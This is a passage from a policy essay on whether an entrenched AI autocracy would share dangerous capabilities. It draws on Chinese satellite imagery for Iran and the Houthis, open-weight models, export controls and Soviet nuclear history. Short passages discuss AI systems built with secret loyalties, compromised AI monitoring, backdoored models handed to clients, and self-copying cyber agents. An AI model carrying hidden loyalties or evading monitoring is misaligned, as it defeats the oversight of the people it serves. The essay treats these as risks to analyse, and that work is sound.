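Autocracies and weak democracies also bought more of this technology from China in years with more unrest, which the researchers measured by counting events such as protests in news reports. An increase of one standard deviation in unrest was associated with a 7 to 10 percentage point higher chance of a Chinese deal that year. The simplest estimate falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and those that allow for each country's own trend are right at it. The researchers found no such rise in established democracies, in purchases from the United States, or in purchases of other advanced Chinese technology, but they found a similar pattern in imports of Chinese arms.

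This suggests that demand explains much of the trade. Governments that fear their own people look for tools of repression, and China has many to sell because its police forces have paid companies to develop them. Beijing may also subsidise the exports as part of its foreign policy, but the researchers had no data to test that. Countries that received more Chinese aid were no more likely to buy. American self-restraint doesn't seem to be the main reason. Only three of the 23 American firms in the data had announced bans on such sales, the first in 2018, and China's tilt towards autocracies also appears in earlier deals, though it is smaller and less certain.

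It is harder to tell whether the technology keeps rulers in power. One of the 21 autocracies and weak democracies that bought an above-median amount of Chinese surveillance AI during unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. With so few countries, chance would produce a gap at least this unusual nearly one time in five. Elections also became less fair in countries that bought Chinese systems during unrest, but the same seems true of those that bought American ones. Beraja and colleagues think the purchases and the decline may both result from a government's decision to tighten its control.

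A camera network mainly threatens the people who live under it. China loses nothing if a customer resells the system, and no foreign army becomes stronger. These sales are therefore weak evidence of how freely China would share AI that could hurt China itself. They matter more because they help other autocracies entrench themselves.

### Chang Guang and satellite images for armed groups

Military help is a better test because the recipient uses it against other countries. The best-documented case involves Chang Guang Satellite Technology, a Chinese company with military ties. It operates the Jilin-1 satellites, which photograph the ground in enough detail to show individual vehicles. China in Space's *U.S. Sanctions Three Chinese Space Firms Over Alleged Iran Ties* puts the fleet at more than a hundred satellites.

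The first known military customer was Wagner, the Russian mercenary group that fought in Ukraine. In November 2022 it signed a contract worth more than $30 million for two of Chang Guang's satellites through a Chinese intermediary, Beijing Yunze, according to a document that AFP saw and VOA reported on. The United States sanctioned both Chinese firms in December 2023. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Imposes Sanctions on More Than 150 Individuals and Entities* (2023), they had provided Wagner with high-resolution images, and Russian forces had used images from Chang Guang's satellites in operations in Ukraine.

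In April 2025 American officials told the Financial Times that the company was also supplying the Houthis with images to help them target warships and merchant vessels in the Red Sea. Malay Mail's *Washington slams China-based satellite firm for ‘unacceptable’ support to Iran-backed Houthis* (2025) reports that the State Department publicly confirmed the accusation and said the help had continued after Washington raised it with Beijing. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy said he was not familiar with the situation. The American government has not published the intelligence behind this claim, so outsiders have less evidence to assess than in the Wagner case.

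Iran had by then bought a satellite of its own, according to leaked Iranian military documents that the Financial Times described in April 2026, in a report The Irish Times also published as *Iran used Chinese spy satellite to target US bases* (2026). In September 2024 the aerospace force of Iran's Revolutionary Guards agreed to pay about 250 million yuan ($36.6 million) for control of TEE-01B, a satellite already in orbit, including technical support and data services. The Financial Times names another Chinese company, Earth Eye, as the builder. China in Space says Chang Guang built it, which would make it closely related to the Jilin-1 satellites, though neither account says it is.

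TEE-01B can capture details about half a metre across. Iran's best previous military satellite had a resolution of about five metres, too coarse to identify an aircraft. According to the documents, TEE-01B photographed Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia on 13, 14 and 15 March 2026, around the time of an attack that damaged five American refuelling planes. It also photographed civilian sites, including a power and desalination plant in the United Arab Emirates.

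Iran's commanders chose what the satellite photographed, but they relied on ground stations belonging to a third Chinese company, Emposat, to send it commands and receive its pictures. This protected Iran's access, since Israel and the United States could bomb stations in Iran but not Chinese ones in other countries. But Emposat could probably have cut Iran off, much as SpaceX cut off Russian troops. Emposat said on 19 April that it had no knowledge of Iran or any military using its services.

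Beijing dismissed the Financial Times report as untrue, according to Prothom Alo's *Iran used Chinese spy satellite to target US bases, FT reports*. A former senior Western intelligence official told the Financial Times that no Chinese company could launch a satellite without approval from someone in the government. That is plausible, but TEE-01B went into orbit in June 2024, three months before Iran signed the contract, so whoever approved the launch may not have known who the customer would be.

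### Sanctions and the strike in Jordan

On 8 May 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese companies. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the U.S. Department of State accuses Earth Eye of providing images to Iran during the war, and Chang Guang of photographing American and allied bases in response to Iranian requests. The United States sanctioned the third firm, MizarVision, for publishing images that showed American military activity. According to China in Space, MizarVision had bought some of its images from Western satellite operators. American operators had stopped publishing images of the region at their government's request, so Chinese firms became a more important source.

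China in Space expects the sanctions to have little effect and notes that Chang Guang and MizarVision kept communicating with the public as if nothing had happened. Chang Guang's history supports this view, since the company had already been under American sanctions for more than a year when the State Department accused it of helping the Houthis.

On 17 July 2026, Iranian missiles killed three soldiers when they hit a housing area where American troops were sleeping at Muwaffaq Salti Air Base in Jordan. Two months later, officials told the Wall Street Journal that Iran had obtained high-resolution images of the base from Chinese sources before and after the attack. The officials did not name the companies that supplied the images or allege that the Chinese government was directly involved. The Jerusalem Post's *Chinese sources gave satellite imagery to Iran for strikes on US bases* summarises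 the Journal's article.

Chinese officials rejected the claim and asked for evidence when senior American officials raised it with them. *US attempts to blame China for Jordan base attack* (Feng, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes a military expert who calls the accusation flimsy and says Washington wants an excuse for its setbacks. A White House official said that no outside help had improved Iran's ability to hit American targets, but other American officials said Iran's accuracy seemed to have improved over the summer. The White House had a reason to play down the matter, because President Trump was due to meet the Chinese leader Xi Jinping on 24 September.

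Even if the officials are right, it is hard to say how much the images helped. Iran also had its own satellites, spies and Russian help, and the location of a large air base is publicly known. Recent images would have been most useful for choosing which building to hit and for checking the damage.

### The CGEarthEye model

So far the case concerns satellite cameras more than AI, but Chang Guang has also developed an AI model to analyse its images. *CGEarthEye* (Yi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by company employees, states that older software and human analysts can no longer keep up with the number of images the Jilin-1 satellites produce.

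CGEarthEye is a family of five models that convert a satellite image into numbers summarising what is in it. The largest has 1.1 billion parameters, less than a thousandth as many as Kimi K3. The team trained the models on 15 million unlabelled images, using two copies of the same network. One copy, the "teacher", received most of an image. The other, the "student", received a small piece of it, a version with up to half of the picture hidden, or in some cases an image of the same place in another season. The student was trained to produce the same summary as the teacher, which required it to recognise features of the landscape that stay the same when the light, season or framing changes.

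An engineer can then adapt the model to a particular job with fairly few labelled examples. Yi and colleagues tested it on four kinds of task, including finding objects and detecting changes between two pictures of the same place. Those two skills would help a farm ministry count greenhouses or an army find parked aircraft and assess strike damage.

The team trained the models for 150 days on 16 A800 chips. Nvidia, an American company, designed the A800 for China after the United States restricted sales of Nvidia's more powerful chips in 2022. The United States restricted the A800 too in October 2023. The training took 57,600 chip-hours, which would cost about $115,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour. Almost any government with enough images could therefore afford to train a useful model for military image analysis, and Chang Guang's main advantage was its image archive.

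No public document shows that CGEarthEye processed the images that Iran or the Houthis used in their attacks. CNBC linked the model to the satellite that Iran reportedly used, but The Defiant's *Nvidia Chips Trained AI for Chinese Satellite Imagery* (2026) notes that the available records do not establish that Iran used the model in that operation. Iran may not have needed it, because a trained analyst can examine a few pictures of a known air base by eye. AI is much more useful for searching thousands of pictures for something that moves. Hindustan Times' *Chinese satellite intel helped Iran target US bases, track Hormuz ships* (2026) relays a report that Chinese data had made Iran better at tracking ships through the Strait of Hormuz. An image model could help with such tracking, though no public evidence shows that one did.

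Yi and colleagues also said they would publish the model's code and weights. If Chang Guang did so, both Iran and the United States could use CGEarthEye without asking permission.

### Models that anyone can download

When a company publishes a model's weights, it gives the model to everyone, including its own government's enemies. A state that wanted to strengthen its allies would be unlikely to choose this method. Companies release weights mainly to win users and attract developers, so the releases are better evidence of commercial competition than of state strategy, although recipients gain the capability whatever the motive.

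The open-weight models that allies and proxies get are not far behind the best. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. The gap seems wider in hacking. The research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), published in October. These figures leave out the stronger models that the leading American laboratories have not released.

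A lag of a few months still helps defenders. A software company with access to the best closed model can use that time to find and fix flaws in its software before attackers can find them with a free model. The lag doesn't help organisations that are slow to install fixes, as many hospitals and local governments are.

Attackers already use these models. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. Open release has therefore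 contributed to real harm, though far short of a global catastrophe.

American firms also release weights. By Raschka's calculation, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the closed models. On these figures, if every Chinese company had kept its weights private, the public would have had models about three months older. The true difference could be larger, because competition from free Chinese models may be one reason American companies publish theirs. Open models from democracies have also reached foreign armies. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built an intelligence tool on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, although Meta's terms prohibited military use.

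### China's new export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of a model through a website, an app or a programming interface. A Chinese company could therefore keep selling hosted access without a licence but would need one to install a restricted model in a customer's data centre. The draft would mostly restrict transfers that China could not reverse.

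The draft makes a large exception for open-weight models. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or research papers, and would give future open-source exports simplified licensing. Kimi K3 would remain available, and the published method behind CGEarthEye would presumably be exempt too. Even simplified licensing would give the ministry a chance to block the release of a model it considered too dangerous, or too valuable to give to the United States. Until the final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

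The ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. That aim is hard to separate from protecting China's lead over commercial rivals, since both require the same licences. A clearer sign of restraint would be a refusal to license something that a friendly government, such as Russia's or Iran's, wanted to buy. The controls make it easier for Beijing to stop a Chinese counterpart of A. Q. Khan, because Chinese officials would at least have a list of restricted goods and a duty to ask where they were going, whereas Pakistani officials had almost no means of checking what Khan shipped. But the Chinese government can still license whatever it likes.

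The drone controls that took effect on 18 November raise the same question but have more precise terms. According to Militarnyi's *China to Tighten Export Controls on Drone Engines, Autopilots and Communication Systems* (2026), they cover drones that can fly for three hours or more, some with a range of at least 300 kilometres, and some with shorter flight times that an operator can control beyond the line of sight in strong wind. They also cover certain autopilots, engines, radio equipment and powerful electric motors. Exporters have to tell customs who will use the goods and for what purpose, and the rules penalise illegal resale and any undeclared use.

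Those provisions are aimed at onward transfer, which other drone suppliers have done little to prevent. But Militarnyi, a Ukrainian outlet, expects that Russia could still obtain parts with Beijing's approval, while Ukraine, which gets some of its Chinese components through intermediaries in Poland and the Czech Republic, could face delays and higher prices. The controls would then be a form of military aid to Russia. By early December they had been in force for less than three weeks, and no one had published evidence of which licences Beijing was granting.

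## Whether an entrenched AI autocracy would transfer more or less

None of the autocracies that exported missiles, drones and centrifuges was entrenched. Their rulers had to worry about coups, uprisings or rivals within the party, and at least one of them gave away nuclear technology partly because of such threats. Rulers who no longer feared removal from within might share more or less than their predecessors, depending on which motives for sharing and restraints on it remained.

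80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism* describes a possible regime that uses AI to gain a military lead, conquers or intimidates its rivals, monitors everyone else's technological progress, and crushes anyone who starts to build power. Such a regime would hoard its capabilities. Bryan Caplan worries most about a totalitarian world government, which would have no foreign allies to arm. But an entrenched regime that did not dominate the world would still have enemies, and so would have reasons to arm other countries against them.

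### Power and money

By Kroenig's logic, a state loses most by arming a country it could otherwise invade. AI could increase the number of such countries, because a regime with huge numbers of drones and autonomous vehicles could threaten places that its soldiers could not reach. The regime would then have more to lose from the spread of powerful weapons, and more reason to press other governments not to share them.

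A regime that was strong in its own region but weaker than a distant rival might share dangerous capabilities selectively. Kroenig argued in 2010 that American officials were wrong to expect Russia and China to share their view of Iran's nuclear programme, because an Iranian bomb would threaten those two countries less and might even benefit them by constraining the United States. An entrenched regime in a similar position could keep dangerous capabilities from its own neighbours while supplying them to its rival's neighbours.

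An entrenched regime can still be weak abroad. Small and poor governments can already buy surveillance systems, and a ruler needs far less technology to control a capital city than to fight a great power. The argument from power is therefore a reason to expect restraint only from the strongest entrenched regimes.

Money should matter less to a regime whose AI systems had made it rich. China's history offers some support for this. The Congressional Research Service's *China* (2026) quotes a 1983 American intelligence estimate that said China had been exporting nuclear materials without international inspection since 1981 "mainly to earn hard currency". Chinese leaders had realised in 1979 that they could not afford their modernisation plans, so they told ministries to sell surpluses. This is better evidence for a financial motive than Kroenig's statistics, although nuclear material exports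 do not always meet his definition of sensitive assistance. China's government exported less nuclear material and technology after the country became much richer, but other changes over the same period may also explain the decline.

Even a rich regime would want things it could not supply for itself, such as certain chips or minerals, or the use of a foreign port. Copying a model costs almost nothing, so the regime could trade AI for them at little expense. A regime under sanctions would have a stronger reason to barter, as Russia did when it gave North Korea air defences and missile data in return for ammunition.

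### Insiders and outside critics

A. Q. Khan's security staff answered to Khan. If AI systems had compared his purchases with his laboratory's output and checked every crate, they would probably have detected that he was buying twice as many components as Pakistan needed. A regime that watched its staff this closely should lose fewer capabilities to smugglers.

However, someone could corrupt the monitoring system itself. Forethought warns that people could build AI systems with a secret loyalty to one person, and that an entire AI workforce could derive from a few compromised systems. It considers the leaders of AI projects the most dangerous, but foreign adversaries might also plant such loyalties. A traitor who controlled the monitoring system could copy the regime's best model in an afternoon and delete the record. AI monitoring might therefore make leaks rarer but much more serious.

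Monitoring would not prevent sales that the rulers approved, and the country would have no free press, independent court or opposition party to expose them. Foreigners might still discover them, as when Western intelligence services uncovered much of Khan's trade and investigators identified North Korean missiles from wreckage in Ukraine. The transfer of a model would be harder to detect because it requires no physical shipment and leaves no wreckage.

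A regime that monitored its people closely would also lose the excuse that it did not know about private sales. The Congressional Research Service cites American government sources as saying that the Chinese government has ended its direct involvement in nuclear and missile transfers, but that Chinese firms and individuals continue to supply programmes in Iran, North Korea and Pakistan. Vann Van Diepen, a former American official, said in 2017 that Beijing had not made enough effort to stop them, and that after more than 20 years "it becomes a choice". Other governments would conclude sooner that a regime known to watch everyone was choosing to allow such sales. If the regime feared their reaction, it would have a reason to stop private sales as well as its own.

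### Rulers who expect to stay

Nikita Khrushchev lost power on 14 October 1964, two days before China tested its first atomic bomb, so his successors had to deal with the nuclear-armed neighbour he had helped to create. Rulers who expect to govern for decades would have to deal with the consequences of a transfer themselves, so they have more reason to ask who will own the capability in 30 years and whether that owner will still be friendly.

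This restraint could disappear in a war. A regime that is safe from its own people may still fall to an invader, and rulers who might not survive the year will care little about the distant future.

New leaders often abandon their predecessors' policies, so long rule also removes one way of correcting bad ones. 80,000 Hours suggests that error correction could keep an AI system's goals and methods constant after the system took over from a dictator. It cites a report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman as the most extensive discussion it has seen of whether AI could keep a ruler's control in place over the long term. If the fixed methods included arming certain allies, the policy could continue long after it stopped serving any purpose. A system that had fixed goals but could choose its methods might drop a harmful policy faster than an ageing dictator would.

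### Strong clients and dependent ones

A well-armed client is more useful against an enemy but needs its protector less. According to the Wilson Center's *Sino-Soviet Nuclear Relations*, Khrushchev was at first reluctant to share nuclear technology with China because doing so could have eroded Soviet military superiority within the socialist bloc.

When Moscow did share weapons technology, it kept a lead. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012), a study based on Chinese and Russian archives and interviews, reports that Soviet bomb experts could lecture only on the parts of a 1951 design they had been responsible for. Soviet leaders rejected a proposal to share a more advanced device. The R-2 missiles China received had already left Soviet service. An officer sent to train Chinese missile crews had orders to discuss only the equipment Moscow had delivered and to ask Moscow for instructions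 if in doubt.

An AI supplier could keep a similar lead by sharing an older model or offering only hosted access. It might also build a secret loyalty into a model before giving it away, to keep some control over a copy it could not take back. A client that suspected this would look for another supplier or try to develop its own models.

### Why the Soviet Union stopped helping China

Khrushchev helped China in large part because his position at home was insecure. Shen and Xia argue that he agreed in 1954 to support civilian nuclear research because he wanted Mao Zedong's backing in the struggle to succeed Stalin. In June 1957 rivals in the Soviet leadership tried to remove him. He defeated them, and on 5 July sent a colleague to Beijing to ask for Mao's support, which Mao gave. Moscow had been avoiding Chinese requests for help with nuclear weapons, but on 22 July it told Beijing that it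 was willing to help with advanced military technology. In an agreement that October, it promised China a sample atomic bomb with blueprints, equipment for enriching uranium, and help with missiles.

Shen and Xia infer the motive mainly from this timing, which fits their explanation better than Kroenig's suggestion that Moscow acted partly because it feared an American attack on China after a crisis over Taiwan. The 1958 crisis came after the agreement, although an earlier one in 1954–55 could have played a part. If Shen and Xia are right, a Soviet leader whom nobody could remove would have had much less reason to promise Mao a bomb.

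In the summer of 1958 China bombarded Jinmen, an island held by Taiwan, without consulting Moscow. The Soviet Union then publicly promised nuclear protection to an ally whose next move it could not predict. China also stalled when Moscow asked to examine an unexploded American Sidewinder missile, and then delivered it without its heat sensor.

Khrushchev began to delay sending the sample bomb. Soviet officials asked China to build a special storeroom for it and then complained that it was not secure enough. By one account, the bomb and its documents sat under guard in sealed railway cars for about six months, until a deputy minister telephoned the Central Committee to ask what to do with them. Khrushchev then called a meeting and decided not to send them.

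In its *Letter from the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Central Committee* (1959), the Soviet leadership told Beijing that Western governments might learn of the transfer and abandon the Geneva talks on banning nuclear tests. It suggested returning to the question in about two years and promised that Soviet nuclear weapons would protect the whole socialist camp in the meantime. The talks were probably not the main reason Moscow withheld the bomb. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) notes that Moscow resumed testing in September 1961 but still never delivered it.

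Fear explains the decision better. The Russian arms control expert Roland Timerbaev wrote that Khrushchev was afraid China would drag the Soviet Union into a war with the West. The historian Victor Gobarev thought Khrushchev had realised that Mao could one day use the weapons against the Soviet Union.

All the Soviet nuclear specialists had left China by the end of August 1960, when only nine of the 30 promised industrial projects were complete. Their withdrawal delayed China's bomb but didn't prevent it. Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at the Soviet embassy, later called the refusal to send the sample a "blunder" because it came too late to stop the programme and left Moscow without leverage.

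The Soviet Union then helped to write the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This was partly a return to an older policy. Selezneva (2025), in *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT*, writes that both superpowers had refused to transfer nuclear weapons to other states since the start of the nuclear age. Moscow was again motivated by fear, this time that an American plan for a nuclear-armed NATO force would bring West Germany closer to a bomb. CNA describes how Moscow and Washington settled that dispute between 1964 and 1966. According to the Wilson Center, the Soviet Union designed the treaty with the United States over the objections of China, Albania and Romania. ISSF's *Forum 8*, a set of essays by historians, argues that the superpowers worked together because both wanted to keep the bomb from friends as well as enemies. A powerful autocracy can therefore work with its main democratic rival to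 limit the spread of a weapon, even while the two threaten each other with it.

### Why China joined the treaty

China's declared policy in the 1960s was to support the spread of nuclear weapons in order to break the "hegemony of the superpowers", according to The National Interest's *China and Non-Proliferation*. Its later help to Pakistan had more specific aims. A Pakistani bomb would balance India, according to *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (Medeiros, 2002), a doctoral thesis that draws on interviews with American and Chinese officials. Chinese engineers also wanted to learn about Pakistan's centrifuges, which were more modern than their own enrichment equipment.

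According to Medeiros, China changed course and joined the treaty in 1992 partly because Chinese officials had come to think that the treaty made their country safer. They also wanted to repair China's image after the army killed protesters in Beijing in 1989, and they needed good relations with the United States, a major source of technology and buyer of Chinese exports.

China's dealings with Iran show the effect of trade pressure most clearly. China dropped plans to sell Iran a 20-megawatt research reactor around September 1992, when the US Congress was about to vote on whether to make China's normal trade terms conditional on its behaviour. A Chinese official blamed "technical reasons", but American officials said that China would cancel the deal permanently only if Congress left the trade terms alone. China suspended the sale of two larger reactors in 1995 and promised in 1997 to end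 new nuclear trade with Iran. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed all of these sales under inspection, so China gave up more than the treaty required.

American pressure worked less well where Chinese leaders did not share the American view of the danger. Few thought missiles were as destabilising as nuclear weapons, and many linked their promises on missiles to American arms sales to Taiwan. Missile exports to Iran and Pakistan continued. Medeiros concludes that American policy mostly sped up and broadened changes that had already begun, and that promises extracted by pressure alone were unreliable.

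It was also hard to separate China from Pakistan, its closest partner. The Diplomat's *China, Pakistan, and Nuclear Non-Proliferation* (2015) argues that American pressure did little to limit Chinese help, noting that China announced a new nuclear project in Pakistan barely two months before joining the treaty. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2004) show that in late 1992 American officials still worried about China's work with Pakistan's weapons programmes. By then China had given Pakistan a bomb design and highly enriched uranium, so it had less left to withhold.

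China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in May 2004. Lucas, in *China Enters the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, welcomed this because all five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty could now coordinate their export rules. The group's guidelines prohibit selling reactors to countries such as Pakistan that do not open all their nuclear facilities to inspection. Yet Hibbs (2011), in *Moving Forward on China, Pakistan, and the NSG*, reported that China was planning two more reactors in Pakistan. The Congressional Research Service now lists five Chinese reactor projects at Pakistan's Chashma site, and the United States accepts only the first two as consistent with China's commitments. A civilian power reactor is much less dangerous than a bomb design, so China's policy did change, but it made an exception for a favoured ally.

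Over several decades, China became more cautious as it grew stronger, as Kroenig's theory predicts. But China could not send large forces far abroad in 1992, so trade and reputation explain the timing better.

### Which pressures would still work

An entrenched regime should fear a dangerous ally at least as much as Khrushchev did. A reckless client can draw its supplier into a war whether or not the supplier holds elections, and foreign defeat is the main threat an entrenched ruler still faces.

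Trade pressure would probably be weaker. China's leaders wanted American customers and technology for an economy that had to employ hundreds of millions of people. A ruler whose AI systems did most of the country's work would have less to fear from closed factories and angry workers. But the regime would still need chips, and unless it could make advanced ones itself, a threat to cut off its supply might have the same effect as the 1992 vote in Congress.

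Foreign persuasion might weaken the most. Medeiros traces how China developed a community of arms control specialists, partly through contact with foreigners. Chinese weapons scientists attended summer meetings run by the American Union of Concerned Scientists, and some later pressed their foreign ministry to pay more attention to missile defence. Such specialists also helped the government draft and carry out its promises on nuclear exports. If a ruler replaced them with AI advisers, foreign experts would have nobody to befriend or convince. The AI advisers might be able to give the same arguments, but that would help little if the ruler had trained them to agree with him.

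Pressure also takes time to work. About 20 months passed between the Soviet promise of a sample bomb and the decision to withhold it, and during that time Khrushchev saw how China behaved as an ally, including in the crisis over Jinmen. A supplier can send model weights within hours of deciding to, so if a similar crisis later changed its mind, the recipient would already have the model.

Refusal by one supplier may also be less effective than it used to be. Gheorghe (2019) argues in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* that the United States and the Soviet Union restricted competition between nuclear suppliers, and warns that the conditions for doing so may be eroding. If there were several rival AI suppliers, a client refused by one could turn to another. An entrenched regime that wanted to keep the client would then have a reason to share capabilities it would rather withhold.

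### Three invented regimes

These pressures would affect regimes very differently. The table gives a best guess for three hypothetical regimes, all equally safe from their own people.

| Regime | Would probably share | Would probably withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant power | Surveillance systems, hosted access to AI, satellite images, older conventional weapons | Weights of its best models, nuclear and biological weapons and the means to make them |
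| Sanctioned middle power at war | Drones, missiles and the factories to make them, hacking tools, model weights, perhaps some nuclear technology | Finished nuclear weapons, contagious pathogens |
| Small client state | Drones and other weapons that its patron tolerates, use of its territory, its own police methods | Anything that would make its patron cut it off |

**The dominant power** resembles the Soviet Union of the 1960s, with a ruler who does not need a foreign leader's backing to stay in power. It would probably share fewer catastrophic capabilities than Khrushchev did and might support a treaty against their spread. It could keep clients dependent by hosting the models they use, unless a war with an equal rival meant that allies needed their own copies. Even in peacetime, it would have little reason to withhold surveillance systems from friendly rulers, so it could help create other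 entrenched regimes less cautious than itself.

**The middle power** would have the strongest motives to share. It needs ammunition and money now, it is already fighting, and its enemies have already imposed most of the sanctions they can. Model weights would be attractive to trade or sell, though its best models might be only slightly better than free ones, which would make the transfer matter less. North Korea's help with Syria's reactor suggests that such a regime might also share nuclear technology with a distant friend. Fear of retaliation should still stop it from handing over a finished bomb, and the risk of infecting its own population is a reason not to share a contagious pathogen. Entrenchment could prolong the period when these motives are strongest by letting the ruler continue a war that a coup or popular revolt would otherwise have ended.

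**The small client** may owe its entrenchment to a patron's technology. If its surveillance runs on the patron's computers, the patron could threaten the ruler's hold on power by cutting off the service, which is more leverage than most protectors have over their allies. The client would then avoid transfers the patron opposed, but it could be a useful intermediary for transfers the patron wanted to be able to deny. It would become more dangerous if it had its own copy of the model's weights and the patron collapsed or lost interest. Like North Korea after the Soviet collapse, it would need money and have no protector to offend. It might have little of value to sell except the model, which it could sell to any number of buyers.

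## How the spread of capabilities adds to the risk of catastrophe

The danger from a transfer depends on the most harm the capability could do, who ends up with it, and how long they have it. For example, a regime could arm its clients with drones or a contagious pathogen, but only the pathogen could kill a large part of humanity.

### The worst each capability could do

| Capability | Plausible worst case from one holder | What limits the harm |
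|---|---|---|
| Surveillance systems | Lasting repression in one country | They cover only the holder's own territory |
| Drones and conventional missiles | Ruined cities, a closed trade route | Each weapon hits one target, and stocks run out |
| Nuclear weapons | Millions of deaths from a small arsenal, perhaps the collapse of civilisation from a very large one | The number of warheads |
| Engineered contagious pathogens | A pandemic worse than any natural one | Vaccines, quarantine and the pathogen's own biology |
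| AI agents that attack infrastructure | Long loss of power and water in many countries | Manual controls, backups and the speed of repair |

Conventional weapons can kill a great many people, but no plausible number of them would end civilisation. Russia launched more than 6,000 drone attacks a month on Ukraine in late 2025, and Ukraine kept fighting.

Nuclear weapons could destroy civilisation, but probably only in arsenals like those of the United States and Russia. A client state newly armed with five bombs could destroy several cities. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz (1981) observed in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* that states with few warheads would do less damage to others, even while destroying themselves, and that "the biggest international dangers come from the strongest states".

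A pathogen that first infects only a few people can spread to everyone because it copies itself. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the Black Death killed about half of Europe's population without any human engineering. They also reported in 2025 that some AI systems without safeguards already outperformed experts on many virology tests. However, answering test questions is easier than producing a biological weapon. The specialists Bajema and Zarka interviewed doubted that AI would change most actors' decisions about pursuing one. Terrorists usually stay with methods they know, and conventional weapons are easier to get and control.

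AI agents are similarly worrying because they could multiply. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, note that a drone that escapes its operators soon runs out of fuel, whereas an AI agent could copy itself to computers around the world and survive the loss of any one of them. They knew of no public evidence that a state had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind. To illustrate the damage one might do, they cite WannaCry and NotPetya, two simple self-spreading programs that caused more than $14 billion in damage in 2017.

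That is a lot of money but far from the end of civilisation. Dubber and Lazar define catastrophe as starting at about the scale of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed roughly 230,000 people. To threaten civilisation, an attack would have to keep power and water off across much of the world for months. This is conceivable because some electrical equipment takes years to replace, but it is the least certain entry in the table.

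### A simple model of more holders

Suppose that N states or groups hold a capability that could cause a global catastrophe, and that each has the same chance p of causing one in any given year. The chance that one holder gets through one year without a catastrophe is 1 − p. Over T years there are N × T such holder-years. If they are all independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

1 − (1 − p)^(NT)

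If each holder has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe over 50 years is about 14% with three holders and about 45% with twelve. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody knows the annual chance for any of these capabilities. Four times as many holders produce only about three times the risk, because a second catastrophe does not add to the chance of at least one.

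Nuclear history offers a rough check on p. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, and together they have accumulated about 500 holder-years since August 1945 without using one in war. The chance of no such use over that period would be about 61% if p were 0.1%, but only 5% if p were 0.6%. The record is therefore good evidence against a very high p, but it is not enough to distinguish 0.1% from a much lower value.

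Forecasts suggest a lower figure for nuclear weapons. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), Williams, Karger and colleagues asked 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with strong records of accurate prediction, how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least ten million people before 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster said 1%. Spread evenly over nine states and about 20 years, these answers imply values of p of about 0.03% and 0.006%. Few of the participants came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, where some of the most likely wars would start.

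### Unequal holders, deterrence and better defences

The total risk depends heavily on the most dangerous holders. Suppose that eleven cautious governments each have a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and one reckless group has a 1% chance. Over 50 years the chance of catastrophe is about 43%, almost the same as if all twelve had the average annual risk, and the reckless group accounts for nearly all of it. Arming ten cautious allies could therefore add less risk than arming one reckless proxy.

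The nuclear experts seem to consider Iran more dangerous than an average nuclear state. They said that if Iran acquired nuclear weapons, their estimate of the risk of catastrophe would rise by half. In the simple model, a tenth nuclear state of average danger would raise it by only about a ninth, so the experts were in effect counting Iran as four or five average states. Part of the reason may be how other countries would respond, since Israel might attack Iran and Saudi Arabia might want a bomb too.

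The number of holders can also grow as recipients pass the capability on. If each new recipient has a 50% chance of passing it to one more, an original transfer creates two holders on average. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models another way the number could grow. AI could help governments hide nuclear programmes or help inspectors find them. If technology helps hiding more than detection for a long time, each secret attempt is more likely to escape detection, and governments make more attempts. The paper bases its figures for these extra attempts on what seems plausible rather than on precedent, so it explains how the two effects could compound but cannot predict the number of new nuclear states.

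Deterrence violates the assumption that holders' risks are independent. Fear of retaliation lowers a government's p by an amount that depends on who else is armed. Crises also endanger several holders at once. If nuclear use tends to cluster, the formula overstates the chance of at least one catastrophe for a given p, but each catastrophe is likely to be larger.

Better defences can lower p over time. If p halved every ten years, perhaps because vaccines came faster and power companies repaired their software sooner, the chance of catastrophe with twelve holders would fall from 45% to 16%. But attackers improve too, and an AI system that gets better at finding flaws could raise p for anyone who has it.

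### The unilateralist's curse

Dangerous capabilities can spread even when every holder means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several agents who can each take an action that affects everybody. Each wants only the common good and acts if it estimates that the action's value is positive, but the estimates contain random errors. If the action is harmful, most agents will refrain, but a single agent that badly overrates the benefits will still take it.

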